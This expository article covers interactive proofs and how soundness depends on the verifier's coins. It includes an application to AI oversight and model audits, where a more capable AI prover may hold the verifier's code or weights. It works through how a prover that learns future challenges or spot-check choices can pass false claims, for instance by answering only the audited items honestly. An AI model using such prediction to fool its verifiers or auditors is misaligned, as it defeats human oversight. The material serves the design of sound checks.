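# Verifier randomness and soundness when the prover can predict or simulate the verifier

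## Interactive proofs and what the prover is assumed to know

An interactive proof is a conversation in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The prover may have far more computing power than the verifier, and it may lie. The verifier cannot determine alone whether the statement is true, but it can toss coins, ask questions (called challenges) that depend on the results, and reject if the answers are wrong. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the model in 1985 and gave its standard form in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). László Babai independently introduced a closely related model in 1985.

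Interactive proofs began in complexity theory and cryptography. Researchers now also use them for AI oversight, where the verifier is a person or a modest program and the prover is a more capable system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies them to AI safety, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies them to audits of AI models. An AI prover may well have the verifier's source code or the weights of the verifying model. Whether it can then predict the verifier's challenges depends on what the theory already lets a prover know.

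Formally, the statement has the form "$x$ belongs to $L$", where $x$ is a string of symbols and $L$ is a set of strings. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, require two things of a verifier $V$ that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of $x$):

- Completeness: if $x$ is in $L$, some prover makes $V$ accept with probability at least 2/3.
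- Soundness: if $x$ is not in $L$, every prover makes $V$ accept with probability at most 1/3.

The probabilities are over the verifier's coins. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any cheating prover can make the verifier accept a false statement. The value 1/3 is a convention. If an honest prover always succeeds, the verifier can run the protocol $k$ times with fresh coins and accept only if every run passes, which reduces a soundness error of $s$ to $s^k$.

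### What the prover has from the start

The soundness condition fixes the verifier's program first and then requires the bound to hold for *every* prover, so a proof of soundness already covers a cheating prover designed around the verifier's source code. Babai and Moran (1988) make this explicit in their version of the model, where the program that declares the winner is "known in advance to both players" and the prover plays optimally. In Goldwasser and colleagues' version, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know its program. It only needs to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

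It helps to see what an optimal prover does with the verifier's program. Sudan and Sastry (2003), in *Lecture 12*, give the calculation. Write $h$ for the transcript, that is, all messages so far, and $p(h)$ for the best chance of acceptance that the prover can still reach from there. When the prover has to answer, it picks the answer $a$ with the highest $p(h,a)$. When the verifier is about to ask, the chance is an average over its possible next questions $q$:

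$$p(h,a)=\sum_{q}\Pr[q \mid h,a]\;p(h,a,q).$$

To find the probabilities in this sum, the prover runs the verifier's program on every coin sequence that fits the transcript. It simulates every possible future of the conversation and works backwards to the best answer. This gives it a probability distribution over the verifier's next question, but not the question itself. For a false statement, the value of this calculation at the start of the conversation is the highest chance of cheating successfully, so the soundness error already includes any advantage the prover gains from simulation.

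Goldwasser and colleagues describe the prover and verifier as machines with tapes. They share the tape that holds $x$ and the tapes that carry messages. Each also has a private work tape and a private random tape, which the other cannot read. A machine tosses a coin by reading the next bit of its random tape, so all the coins exist before the conversation begins. What matters is whether the prover can access them, regardless of when they were generated.

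A protocol has statistical soundness if its soundness bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* defines an interactive proof this way. It defines an interactive argument similarly, but requires soundness only against provers that run in polynomial time, a weaker guarantee called computational soundness. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, say that fooling the verifier of an argument is infeasible rather than impossible. They also let the cheating prover in an argument have extra information, provided it is fixed before the protocol starts. A copy of the verifier's code or weights would count as such information.

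Under statistical soundness, a prover that keeps getting smarter still cannot raise its chance of cheating above the bound, because the bound already covers unlimited intelligence. But an argument stays sound only while some computational problem remains too hard for the prover. Both assume a reliable verifier. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, which is a strong assumption to make about a human reader.

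### Telling two graphs apart

The standard example is proving that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one produces the other. Writing down the renumbering is enough to prove that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that they are not is harder, because with 20 points there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ renumberings to rule out, and no one knows of a short written proof that works in general.

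Goldreich and colleagues found an interactive one. Both parties have the graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$, and the prover claims that they are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose $G_0$ or $G_1$, renumbers its points at random, and sends the resulting graph $H$.
2. The prover says which of the two graphs $H$ came from.
3. The verifier accepts the round if the prover named the right one.

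If the claim is true, $H$ is isomorphic to only one of the two graphs, and a sufficiently powerful prover can find out which. If the claim is false, some renumbering $\sigma$ turns $G_0$ into $G_1$. When the verifier chooses $G_1$ and applies a uniformly random renumbering $\pi$, the result is $H=\pi(G_1)=\pi(\sigma(G_0))$. Applying $\sigma$ and then $\pi$ is also a uniformly random renumbering, so $H$ is equally likely to have come from either graph and gives no information about the verifier's coin flip. The prover is therefore right with probability one half, however much computing power it has.

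A lying prover passes 20 rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, a little less than one in a million. Arora and Barak give an everyday version of the same test. Someone who claims to be able to tell Coke from Pepsi must identify the drinks in two unmarked cups 50 times, and a coin toss decides each time which drink goes on the left.

If the prover sees the coin, the protocol is no longer sound. The prover can repeat the coin back, pass every round with certainty, and leave a transcript just like an honest one. Seeing only the renumbering $\pi$ is as bad, since the prover can undo it and check whether the result is $G_0$ or $G_1$ (two isomorphic graphs normally still differ in their numbering). A prover that can guess each coin with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 passes 20 rounds about once in 27,000 attempts, which is still rare but about 38 times as likely as with even odds.

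### A spot check

The same dependence on coins appears in a more familiar kind of checking. Suppose a prover hands over a document of 1,000 passages, 100 of them false. The verifier has time to check 50 passages thoroughly, and draws them at random after it has received the document. Each draw misses the false passages with probability 0.9, so the liar escapes with probability about $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. (If the verifier never draws the same passage twice, the figure is 0.45%.)

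A liar that knows the 50 passages in advance writes those honestly, puts its 100 falsehoods among the other 950, and is certain to escape. If it knows only 25 of the 50, its chance of escaping is about 6.5%, more than ten times its chance when it knows none. Even if the liar knows none of the 50, the check works well only when a substantial proportion of the passages are false. With 10 false passages instead of 100, the liar escapes about 60% of the time.

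The timing here differs from that in the graph protocol. Once the verifier has the document, it can read its list of 50 aloud, because the prover can no longer change anything. Handing over the document works as a commitment, a message that fixes the prover's later answers before the prover sees a challenge. Babai remarks in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that proofs of this form, where the prover writes first and the verifier tosses coins afterwards, are publishable. Any reader can toss the coins later.

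Couteau and colleagues use spot checks to audit models. A model's owner claims a score, such as the share of prompts that the model answers safely, and the verifier wants to know whether the claim is right to within a gap $g$. In their simplest protocol, the verifier names on the order of $1/g^2$ test items, the owner returns its result for each, and the verifier re-evaluates on the order of $1/g$ of them. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that means about 400 items and 20 re-evaluations, up to constant factors. So few re-evaluations are enough because the owner has to misreport many items to shift the score by $g$. If the owner misreports 5% of the items, 20 random re-evaluations catch it 64% of the time and 60 catch it 95% of the time.

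The owner can safely see the 400 items when it answers, since its model is already final, but it must not see which ones the verifier will re-evaluate. Couteau and colleagues explicitly assume that the auditor collects the data after training, that no one modifies the model during the audit, and that the owner does not know the data points in advance. Where a program generates the test data from random bits, they suggest taking those bits from a trusted third party or from public values that are hard to guess, such as lottery results.

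### A verifier without coins

Suppose the verifier tosses no coins. Its first question then depends only on $x$, and each later question depends only on $x$ and the messages so far. The prover can therefore work out the whole exchange before it starts, by computing the first question, choosing an answer, computing the next question, and so on. It can then send the whole exchange as a single message. The verifier checks that each question is the one it would have asked and that it would have accepted at the end.

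Arora and Barak state this as a theorem: interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier prove exactly the statements in NP, the class of statements that have a short written proof which a deterministic program can check in polynomial time. Every NP statement can be proved this way because the prover can send the written proof in a single message. If the verifier can toss coins, the class grows to PSPACE, everything a computer can decide with polynomial memory, which most researchers believe is far larger than NP. Goldreich (2025), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, concludes that there is no point in interacting with a party that one can easily predict, unless that party has more computing power and can do some of the work.

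A predictable verifier can still be sound. A verifier that checks a complete written proof is perfectly predictable and perfectly sound, because knowing the checker's program does not help a prover solve a system of equations that has no solution. But a protocol designed to use random coins can lose its soundness when it is run without them. With fixed coins, the graph protocol accepts a false claim from any prover that has memorised the right answers. Similarly, a spot check that always reads the same 50 of 1,000 passages leaves the other 950 unchecked.

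If the soundness error were zero, no sequence of coins could lead the verifier to accept a false statement. The prover could then choose a convenient sequence itself and write it down with its answers, and the result would be an ordinary written proof. Interactive proofs with no soundness error therefore exist only for languages in NP, as Goldreich and colleagues note. To go beyond NP, a verifier must accept some chance, however small, that a dishonest prover guesses its coins.

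### Public coins, private coins and four kinds of knowledge

In a private-coin protocol the verifier keeps some of its coins hidden from the prover. In the graph non-isomorphism protocol, for example, the verifier sends $H$ but hides the coin and the renumbering it used to produce $H$. In a public-coin protocol the verifier's messages are just its coins, revealed as soon as it tosses them, and at the end it applies a fixed rule to the transcript. This is Babai's version of the model. He named the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin, after the king and his magician. Arora and Barak explain the names by noting that Merlin sees every coin Arthur has already tossed but cannot predict Arthur's future coins.

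Goldreich and colleagues also have a public-coin protocol for the claim that $G_0$ and $G_1$ *are* isomorphic. The prover sends a graph $H$, made by randomly renumbering the vertices of $G_1$. The verifier tosses a coin and announces the result, and the prover must then show a renumbering between $H$ and the graph the coin selected. If the claim is false, $H$ is isomorphic to at most one of the two graphs, so the prover fails at least half the time. Announcing the coin doesn't help the prover, because it has already sent $H$. A prover that knew the coin before sending $H$ would renumber the selected graph and always pass. Goldreich and colleagues use this fact to show that the protocol reveals nothing about the renumbering between $G_0$ and $G_1$. They construct a program that guesses the coin, prepares $H$ to match, and restarts the round if the guess was wrong. The program needs two attempts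 per round on average, and its conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

Private coins do not expand the set of statements that have interactive proofs. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to convert any private-coin protocol into a public-coin one with two extra messages.

"Knowing the verifier" can therefore mean at least four things, with very different consequences. A prover may know the verifier's program. The definition of soundness already allows for this, so in a protocol with a valid soundness proof, this knowledge can't raise the prover's chance of cheating above the stated error. The prover may also know the verifier's past coins, meaning those revealed or used in rounds that are over. These are harmless as long as later coins are independent of them. For example, the verifier in the graph non-isomorphism protocol could publish each coin after the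 prover's answer without making the next round any easier for the prover.

A prover must not know the verifier's future coins. A verifier that announces all its coins at the start saves several rounds of messages but can lose soundness. *Distributed Interactive Proofs for Planarity with Log-Star Communication* (2025) gives an example. The protocol there compares two long strings by their short fingerprints at a random point $r_1$, and uses another random number, $r_2$, to check that both fingerprints were computed at the same point. If the strings are unequal, a prover that receives $r_1$ and $r_2$ together can search for a different point $r'$ such that the second string's fingerprint at $r'$ equals the first string's fingerprint at $r_1$, and the check with $r_2$ fails to distinguish $r'$ from $r_1$. There are only polynomially many candidates, so the search takes little computation, and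 whenever it finds such a point the verifier wrongly accepts the strings as equal. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's coins with a public hash of the transcript, which lets the prover compute the challenges itself, so its soundness needs a separate justification.

The remaining kind is the verifier's hidden state, which is everything in its memory that has not appeared in a message. In a private-coin protocol, this includes coins the verifier has tossed and still relies on, such as the choice between $G_0$ and $G_1$. It may also include a secret key, or a list of passages the verifier drew before the document arrived. On an ordinary computer, it often includes a seed, a short random string from which a program computes many random-looking bits. A prover that has the program and learns the seed can compute every coin the verifier will toss.

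## Theorems: a prover that sees every coin once it is tossed

A public-coin verifier has no hidden state to protect, so a prover that has its program can compute the verifier's full state at every moment. Researchers have shown in two quite different ways that such a verifier can still check every statement that has an interactive proof.

### Checking a sum with too many terms

The best-known public-coin protocol, sum-check, checks a very long sum. Let $g$ be a polynomial in $n$ variables, with degree at most $d$ in each, and let $p$ be a prime. All arithmetic is modulo $p$. The prover claims that

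$$K=\sum_{b_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{b_n\in\{0,1\}} g(b_1,\dots,b_n).$$

The sum has $2^n$ terms, so for $n=100$ the verifier has no hope of adding them up. It can, however, evaluate $g$ at any single point. The method goes back to Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, and Arora and Barak present it in roughly this form:

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial $h(X)$ that results from leaving the first variable free and summing over all the others. It has one variable and degree at most $d$, so $d+1$ coefficients describe it.
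2. The prover sends a polynomial $s(X)$, which it claims is $h(X)$.
3. The verifier rejects unless $s(0)+s(1)=K$.
4. The verifier draws a random number $r_1$ from $0$ to $p-1$ and sends it to the prover.
5. The prover now has to defend a new claim, that $s(r_1)$ is the sum of $g(r_1,b_2,\dots,b_n)$ over the remaining variables. They repeat the steps with one variable fewer.
6. When only one variable is left, the verifier evaluates $g$ at 0 and 1 itself and compares the sum with the last claim.

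Suppose $K$ is wrong. The true polynomial $h$ would fail step 3, because $h(0)+h(1)$ is the true sum. A lying prover therefore has to send some $s$ that differs from $h$. The difference $s-h$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d$, so it has at most $d$ roots, and $s$ and $h$ agree at no more than $d$ of the $p$ possible challenges. If $r_1$ is any other number, the new claim is false too and the prover is no better off than before. It gets at most one such chance per variable, so the soundness error is at most

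$$\frac{n\,d}{p}.$$

The bound comes from counting the challenges at which two different polynomials can have the same value, and the prover's computing power doesn't affect that number.

### An example modulo 101

Take $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_1x_2$ and $p=101$. At the inputs $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ the values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true sum is 4. Leaving $x_1$ free gives

$$h(X)=g(X,0)+g(X,1)=X+3X=4X.$$

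The prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send $4X$, because $0+4\neq5$. It has to send another line $a+bX$, with $2a+b=5$ so that the line passes the first check. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so whichever line it picks, at most one challenge out of 101 lets it escape. (The general bound is $2/101$, but here the verifier handles the last variable alone, so the prover only gets one chance.)

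Suppose the prover knows in advance that the challenge will be 10. The true line has the value 40 there, so the prover looks for a line that also satisfies $a+10b=40$. Solving the two equations modulo 101 gives $a=59$ and $b=89$, so the prover sends $59+89X$. The verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 and gets $59+148=207$, which is 5 modulo 101. It then announces the challenge 10 and computes $59+890=949$, which is 40 modulo 101. This matches $g(10,0)+g(10,1)=10+30=40$, so the verifier accepts a false claim. If it had drawn 11, the prover's line would have given 28 where the true sum is 44, and the verifier would have rejected.

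The prover can cheat this way for every challenge except 51, which is one half modulo 101. A line's value at one half is half the sum of its values at 0 and 1, so a line with the wrong sum is also wrong at 51. Knowing a random challenge beforehand therefore raises the prover's chance of success from 1 in 101 to 100 in 101.

Learning $r_1$ doesn't help the prover cheat once it has sent its line. With more than two variables, an honest prover needs $r_1$ to compute the next polynomial. So soundness depends on the prover committing to its message before it learns the challenge, not on the verifier keeping the challenge secret afterwards.

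### When the coins can come first

The order matters less if the prover has few messages to choose from. Suppose the verifier in the example draws two challenges instead of one, and compares the prover's line with the true sum at both. The only line that agrees with $4X$ at two different points is $4X$ itself, so a prover that knows both challenges in advance can cheat only if they are the same number (and not 51), which has a probability of slightly under 1%. A prover that doesn't know them succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts.

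Wu gives the general argument in *Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur games*. Suppose the statement is false and each message the prover could send is accepted with probability at most $\varepsilon$. There are $2^{\ell}$ possible messages of $\ell$ bits, so the probability that at least one of them would be accepted is at most $2^{\ell}\varepsilon$. A prover that reads the coins before writing its message therefore succeeds with at most this probability. If the verifier repeats its test until $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-(\ell+2)}$, it can announce its coins first and the prover still cheats with probability at most 1/4. In the example, 101 lines pass the first check and each survives two challenges with probability at most $1/101^2$, so the prover cheats with probability at most $1/101$.

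Complexity theorists use this argument to show that any public-coin proof with a fixed number of rounds can be reduced to two messages, a random string from the verifier and then the prover's answer. Wu notes that when the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, the losses accumulate and the argument fails.

For a long message, the remedy can take as much work as checking everything. In the spot check of 1,000 passages with 100 false ones, a verifier that announced in advance which passages it would read would have to read more than 900 of them to catch the lying prover.

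### From sums to PSPACE

Sum-check can be applied to logical formulas by rewriting them as polynomials. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. A formula that joins many three-variable conditions with "and" becomes a product of small polynomials. The product equals 1 when the variables satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs is the number of solutions. The prover can use sum-check to prove how many solutions there are, or that there are none.

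With 100 variables and 400 conditions, the degree in each variable is at most 400 if no variable occurs twice in one condition. For a prime larger than $2^{100}$, the soundness error is then below $100\times400/2^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{-26}$. The verifier exchanges a hundred short polynomials with the prover and never checks most of the $2^{100}$ cases.

This power comes from the verifier asking about inputs such as $x_1=10$, which have no logical meaning. A false claim about 0/1 inputs can concern a single case out of $2^{100}$, but to defend it the prover must send polynomials that are wrong almost everywhere. The verifier can exploit this only if it has the formula, because it couldn't work out the value of $g$ at 10 from a list of true/false values at 0/1 inputs.

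Lund and colleagues first applied the technique to the permanent, a number computed from a square table. If an $N\times N$ table of zeros and ones records which of $N$ boys could be paired with which of $N$ girls, its permanent is the number of ways to pair off everyone. Their verifier keeps a list of claims about the permanents of smaller and smaller tables. To merge two claims, about tables $C$ and $D$, it asks the prover for the permanent of $C+x(D-C)$ as a polynomial in $x$, then tests that polynomial at a random $x$. The verifier accepts a false value with probability below $N^3/p$, where $p$ is larger than $N!$. For $N=20$, that is less than one in $10^{14}$. Lund and colleagues write that before this result, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could establish little more than NP statements.

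Adi Shamir then extended the method to all of PSPACE. He only needed to handle statements of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$...". Such statements can also describe whether the first player can win a game of limited length. "There is" becomes a sum over 0 and 1, as before, and "for every" becomes a product. Each product can double the degree, so after $k$ products the degree may reach $2^k$, too high for the prover to write its polynomials down.

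Alexander Shen's solution, which Beame (2016), in *Lecture 18*, presents, is to lower the degree after every step. It replaces a polynomial $f$ by

$$x_i\,f(\dots,1,\dots)+(1-x_i)\,f(\dots,0,\dots),$$

where the 1 and the 0 stand in the place of $x_i$. The new polynomial has the same values as $f$ whenever $x_i$ is 0 or 1, but its degree in $x_i$ is only one. The verifier checks each replacement much as it checks a sum. It asks for $f$ as a polynomial in $x_i$ alone, confirms that its values at 0 and 1 fit the current claim, and draws a new random value for $x_i$. This adds on the order of $n^2$ rounds and keeps every message short.

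In the other direction, the optimal prover's calculation needs only polynomial memory, so every statement that has an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Together, the two results give IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of statements that have interactive proofs. In Shamir's protocol, all the verifier's challenges are fresh random numbers that it sends to the prover immediately, so public coins are enough to prove any statement in IP.

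### Proving that a set is large

Four years before that theorem, Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that the two kinds of protocol are equally powerful. Their method turns a private-coin protocol into a public-coin one almost message by message, without going through PSPACE. Its main tool is a way of proving that a set is large.

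Suppose $S$ is a set of strings, far too many to list, and that the prover can demonstrate for any single string that it belongs to $S$. The prover claims that $S$ has at least $K$ elements. The verifier wants to accept if that is true and reject if $S$ has at most $K/2$. Choose $k$ so that $K$ lies between $2^{k-2}$ and $2^{k-1}$. Then:

1. The verifier picks a random hash function $h$, which maps strings to $k$-bit values, and a random $k$-bit target $y$. It sends both to the prover.
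2. The prover looks for an element $x$ of $S$ with $h(x)=y$, and sends it with a demonstration that it belongs to $S$.
3. The verifier accepts the run if both conditions hold.

It works like throwing a dart at a wall with $2^k$ spots, where each element of $S$ covers one spot. The more elements $S$ has, the more likely the dart is to hit a covered spot. If $S$ has at most $K/2$ elements, they cover at most $K/2$ spots, so an answer exists with probability at most $\rho/2$, where $\rho=K/2^k$.

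For a large set, the danger is that many elements pile up on the same targets. To limit this, the verifier draws $h$ from a pairwise independent family, which means that for any two different strings, every pair of hash values is equally likely. (Functions of the form $ax+b$ over a finite field, with random $a$ and $b$, have this property.) Take $K$ elements of $S$. Each one hits $y$ with probability $2^{-k}$, which adds up to $\rho$. This total counts some cases twice, namely those where two elements both hit $y$. There are fewer than $K^2/2$ pairs, and each pair does so with probability $2^{-2k}$, so

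$$\Pr[\text{an answer exists}]\;\ge\;\rho-\frac{\rho^2}{2}\;\ge\;\frac34\,\rho,$$

because $\rho$ is at most 1/2. An honest prover therefore passes a run with probability at least $0.75\rho$, and a dishonest one with probability at most $0.5\rho$. The verifier repeats the test with new hash functions and accepts if the proportion of passes exceeds, say, $0.6\rho$.

### Graph non-isomorphism without secrets

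The set-size protocol can prove that two graphs are not isomorphic without hiding the verifier's coin, as the private-coin test had to. Let $S$ be the set of all graphs isomorphic to $G_0$ or to $G_1$. The prover can show that a graph belongs to $S$ by giving the renumbering. Assume for the moment that neither graph has any symmetry, so that each of the $n!$ renumberings of its points gives a different graph. Then $S$ has $2\cdot n!$ elements if $G_0$ and $G_1$ are not isomorphic, because their two families of renumbered graphs don't overlap, and only $n!$ if they are isomorphic, because the families coincide. The prover therefore proves that the graphs are not isomorphic by showing that $S$ has the larger size.

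Symmetric graphs need a small correction. A path of three points has $3!=6$ renumberings, but they give only three different graphs because swapping the two ends changes nothing. We therefore count pairs, each made up of a graph in $S$ and a renumbering that leaves that graph unchanged. Each of the three graphs has two such renumberings, the identity and the swap of its ends, which gives six pairs. With this count, the sizes are always $2\cdot n!$ and $n!$.

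With 20 points the sizes are about $4.9\times10^{18}$ and $2.4\times10^{18}$, and the hash values have 64 bits. An honest prover finds an answer in at least 22.9% of runs. If the graphs are isomorphic, a lying prover knows the hash function, the target and the verifier's entire program, and can search all $2.4\times10^{18}$ candidates in every run, but no answer exists in at least 86.8% of runs. A verifier that requires 175 passes in 1,000 runs makes a mistake less than once in a thousand, whichever kind of prover it faces.

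In this protocol the statement itself serves as the commitment. The two graphs fix $S$ before the verifier draws $h$ and $y$, and the prover sends nothing else beforehand, so for given graphs it gains nothing by learning the coins early. It does gain if it also chooses the graphs. For a known hash function and target, about one isomorphic pair in eight has an answer on average, and the prover can keep trying pairs until it finds one. Even the full test with 1,000 runs offers little protection, since a program that can try billions of statements is likely to find one that passes, whether the error probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. Arora and Barak similarly note that in general the hash function must be chosen independently of the set, because every fixed hash function behaves very badly on some sets.

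### Converting any private-coin proof

The graph protocol is a special case of a general idea. If a statement is true, most of a private-coin verifier's coin sequences lead it to accept when the prover responds well, and if the statement is false, only a few do, whatever the prover does. So instead of passing a secret test, the prover can prove that the set of accepting coin sequences is large.

The difficulty is that a coin sequence counts as accepting only together with the prover's answers, and the prover must not tailor its answers to coins it wouldn't have seen. For a protocol with a single question and answer, where every question is equally likely, Sudan and Sastry describe a conversion that uses two set-size proofs. In the first, the prover shows that there are many questions to which it has a good answer. A random hash and target determine which question it must exhibit, and the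 prover commits itself to an answer. In the second, it shows that many coin sequences lead the verifier to ask that question and accept that answer. It exhibits one of these sequences, chosen by another random hash and target, and the verifier checks the sequence by running its old program on it.

In *Lecture 15*, Sudan and Glasser (2007) describe the prover as telling the verifier "here's a possible question/answer pair which would have made you accept", and then proving that the verifier was likely to have asked that question.

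Usually some questions are much likelier than others. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2019), in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, explain how Goldwasser and Sipser dealt with this, and with more than one round. The prover sorts the verifier's possible next messages into clusters, so that all messages in a cluster have roughly the same number of accepting coin sequences behind them, say between $2^i$ and $2^{i+1}$. Each round then goes like this:

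1. The prover states how many messages each cluster contains. The verifier checks that the implied total is at least the number of accepting sequences that the prover has claimed so far.
2. The verifier picks the cluster with the most accepting sequences in total, and the two parties use public coins to draw a random message from it.
3. The prover answers this message. It now claims that at least $2^i$ accepting sequences fit the conversation so far, and the next round begins from that claim.

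In the last round, the coins become part of the transcript. The verifier checks that they would have produced all of its messages and led it to accept.

A lying prover starts with a claim that is too high by a large factor, and must remove the excess before this final check. It can remove some in each round because the verifier examines only one cluster. If all the accepting sequences lie in one cluster, the prover can pretend that every other cluster holds almost as many. With $n$ coins there are about $n$ clusters, so Goldreich and Leshkowitz estimate the loss as a factor proportional to $n$ in each round. For a protocol with three rounds and 1,000 coins, true statements would need roughly $10^9$ times as many accepting sequences as false ones. The verifier can create such a gap beforehand by running many copies of the original protocol in parallel, which makes the messages longer but doesn't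 add rounds. Goldreich and Leshkowitz reduced the loss to a constant factor per round by choosing the cluster at random, with probabilities proportional to the clusters' claimed weights, and showed that their method can't avoid some loss of this kind.

The whole conversion costs two extra rounds. Arora and Barak, who count each message as a round, write the theorem as

$$\mathrm{IP}[k]\subseteq \mathrm{AM}[k+2].$$

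Here $\mathrm{IP}[k]$ stands for private-coin proofs with $k$ messages, and AM (for Arthur and Merlin) for public-coin proofs.

Later versions improve on the original conversion in other ways. In the version from *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013), the new verifier runs the old one exactly once. *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2022) gives a version that keeps the number of coins the same up to a constant factor, whereas the original conversion needs many more. This version also lets an honest prover succeed every time, though it may need more rounds than the protocol it starts from.

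The 1986 construction is still in use. *Separating QMA from QCIP with a Classical Oracle* (2026) observes that it keeps the number of queries polynomial when the verifier queries an oracle. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026) applies it to verifiers that read only part of their input and decide where to read next as they go.

### What a perfect simulation of the verifier is worth

In a private-coin protocol, a prover that can simulate the verifier perfectly still doesn't know the coins that the verifier has tossed and kept secret. In a public-coin protocol, it sees those coins too, so only future coins are unknown to it.

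Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem says that this one gap in the prover's knowledge is enough. Whatever a verifier can establish with the help of secrets, some other verifier can establish without any. In Goldreich and Leshkowitz's words, it suffices to ask "random questions (which hide nothing)". A designer who fears that the prover can reconstruct the verifier's reasoning doesn't have to hide the reasoning, at least when the task is to decide whether a statement is true and the honest prover has unlimited computing power. (Some tasks with further requirements do need secrets.)

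The theorem replaces one protocol with another, however, and doesn't make the original safe when the prover sees the coins. A verifier that uses the private-coin graph test and leaks its coins will accept any pair of graphs, even though a public-coin protocol for the same question exists. The theorem also doesn't cover a prover that can predict future coins. In sum-check, a prover that can predict the next challenge can cheat successfully almost every time, as the example modulo 101 shows.

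### The cost to the honest prover

Making the coins public can require much more computation from an honest prover. In the private-coin graph test, the prover only has to decide which of two graphs matches a third. For graphs with 20 points, ordinary software does that in a fraction of a second. In the public-coin version, the prover has to find, among $4.9\times10^{18}$ candidates, one whose hash equals a given 64-bit target. At a billion candidates per second, trying them all would take about 150 years for just one of the 1,000 runs. A faster search may exist, but Arora and Barak think the task seems harder than telling the graphs apart, and they list as an open problem whether a weaker prover would be enough. In sum-check, the honest prover similarly has to add up exponentially many terms.

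This doesn't weaken soundness, because a false statement is no easier to prove than before. But if the honest prover lacks the resources to carry out its part, the verifier also rejects true statements, and the protocol is useless.

The original conversion makes the honest prover's running time grow faster than any polynomial. In *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, Arnon and Rothblum (2021) proved that no general method can avoid this slowdown if it treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes, running them without examining how they work. Their result applies to doubly-efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier is faster still, and soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard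 to invert. Salil Vadhan had proved a similar result in 2000, but his example used an honest prover that was already inefficient.

Their counterexample resembles the graph problem. Two circuits each turn random bits into an output, and the prover claims that no output can come from both. If the claim is false, the two circuits produce identical distributions. A third circuit acts as a trapdoor that makes the honest prover's work easy in the private-coin protocol. The obstacle remains even if the public-coin protocol only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power.

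This rules out a method that works for every protocol, though Arnon and Rothblum call the counterexample "arguably contrived". Individual protocols may still have an efficient public-coin version. A protocol has one if the prover can efficiently estimate how many of the verifier's coin sequences fit an unfinished conversation. When the verifier tosses few coins, the prover can count these sequences exactly. With 20 coins there are about a million sequences, and the prover can go through them all. The conversion then leaves the soundness error unchanged, but the number of rounds grows to about $2rm$ for a protocol with $r$ rounds and $m$ bits of communication. Arnon and Rothblum used this to turn a private-coin test of whether a graph is bipartite (its points fall into two groups, with lines only between the groups) into a public-coin test with an efficient prover, in a setting where no one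 had found such a test before.

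## Theorems: tasks where the verifier still needs secrets

Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to public coins requires the verifier to store a hash function and a target, then check a coin sequence at the end by running its original program on it. A verifier with very little memory can't store the hash function and target, and one with little access to data can't always run the final check. Such verifiers can check some claims only if they keep something hidden from the prover.

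### A verifier that can't remember

A finite-state verifier has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is, so it can't count to the length of the input or store a long passage for later comparison. It reads the input through a head that moves left or right one symbol at a time, and it exchanges single symbols with the prover.

On its own, such a verifier can't tell whether a long string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. With a prover and one hidden coin, it can:

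1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to read the string forwards or backwards, and moves its head to the right end for that.
2. The prover recites the string, symbol by symbol.
3. The verifier compares each symbol with the one under its head and rejects at the first difference.

If the string is a palindrome, an honest recital matches it in both directions. Otherwise the string differs from its reverse, so no recital can match both, and the prover fails with probability at least one half. Repeating the test with fresh coins reduces the prover's chance of cheating successfully, as in the graph test. A prover that sees the coin can recite the string in the direction the verifier is reading and always pass.

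Gezer and Say's *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* cites a result of Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer that a verifier with constant memory cannot check palindromes using only public coins, even with unlimited coins and time. So no conversion from private to public coins can remove the need for secrets in this task. The difference between private and public coins disappears only when the verifier's memory may grow with the input.

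Gezer and Say extend the trick to much harder computations. A machine with $k$ heads is far more powerful than a machine with one, because a head's position on a string of $n$ symbols can store a number up to $n$. The prover describes a run of the $k$-head machine, stating what every head reads at each step. The verifier has only one head, so it secretly picks one of the $k$ to imitate and checks only what the prover says about that head. It sends nothing that depends on its choice. A false description is false about at least one head, so the verifier catches it with probability at least $p_{\min}$, the probability of its least likely choice.

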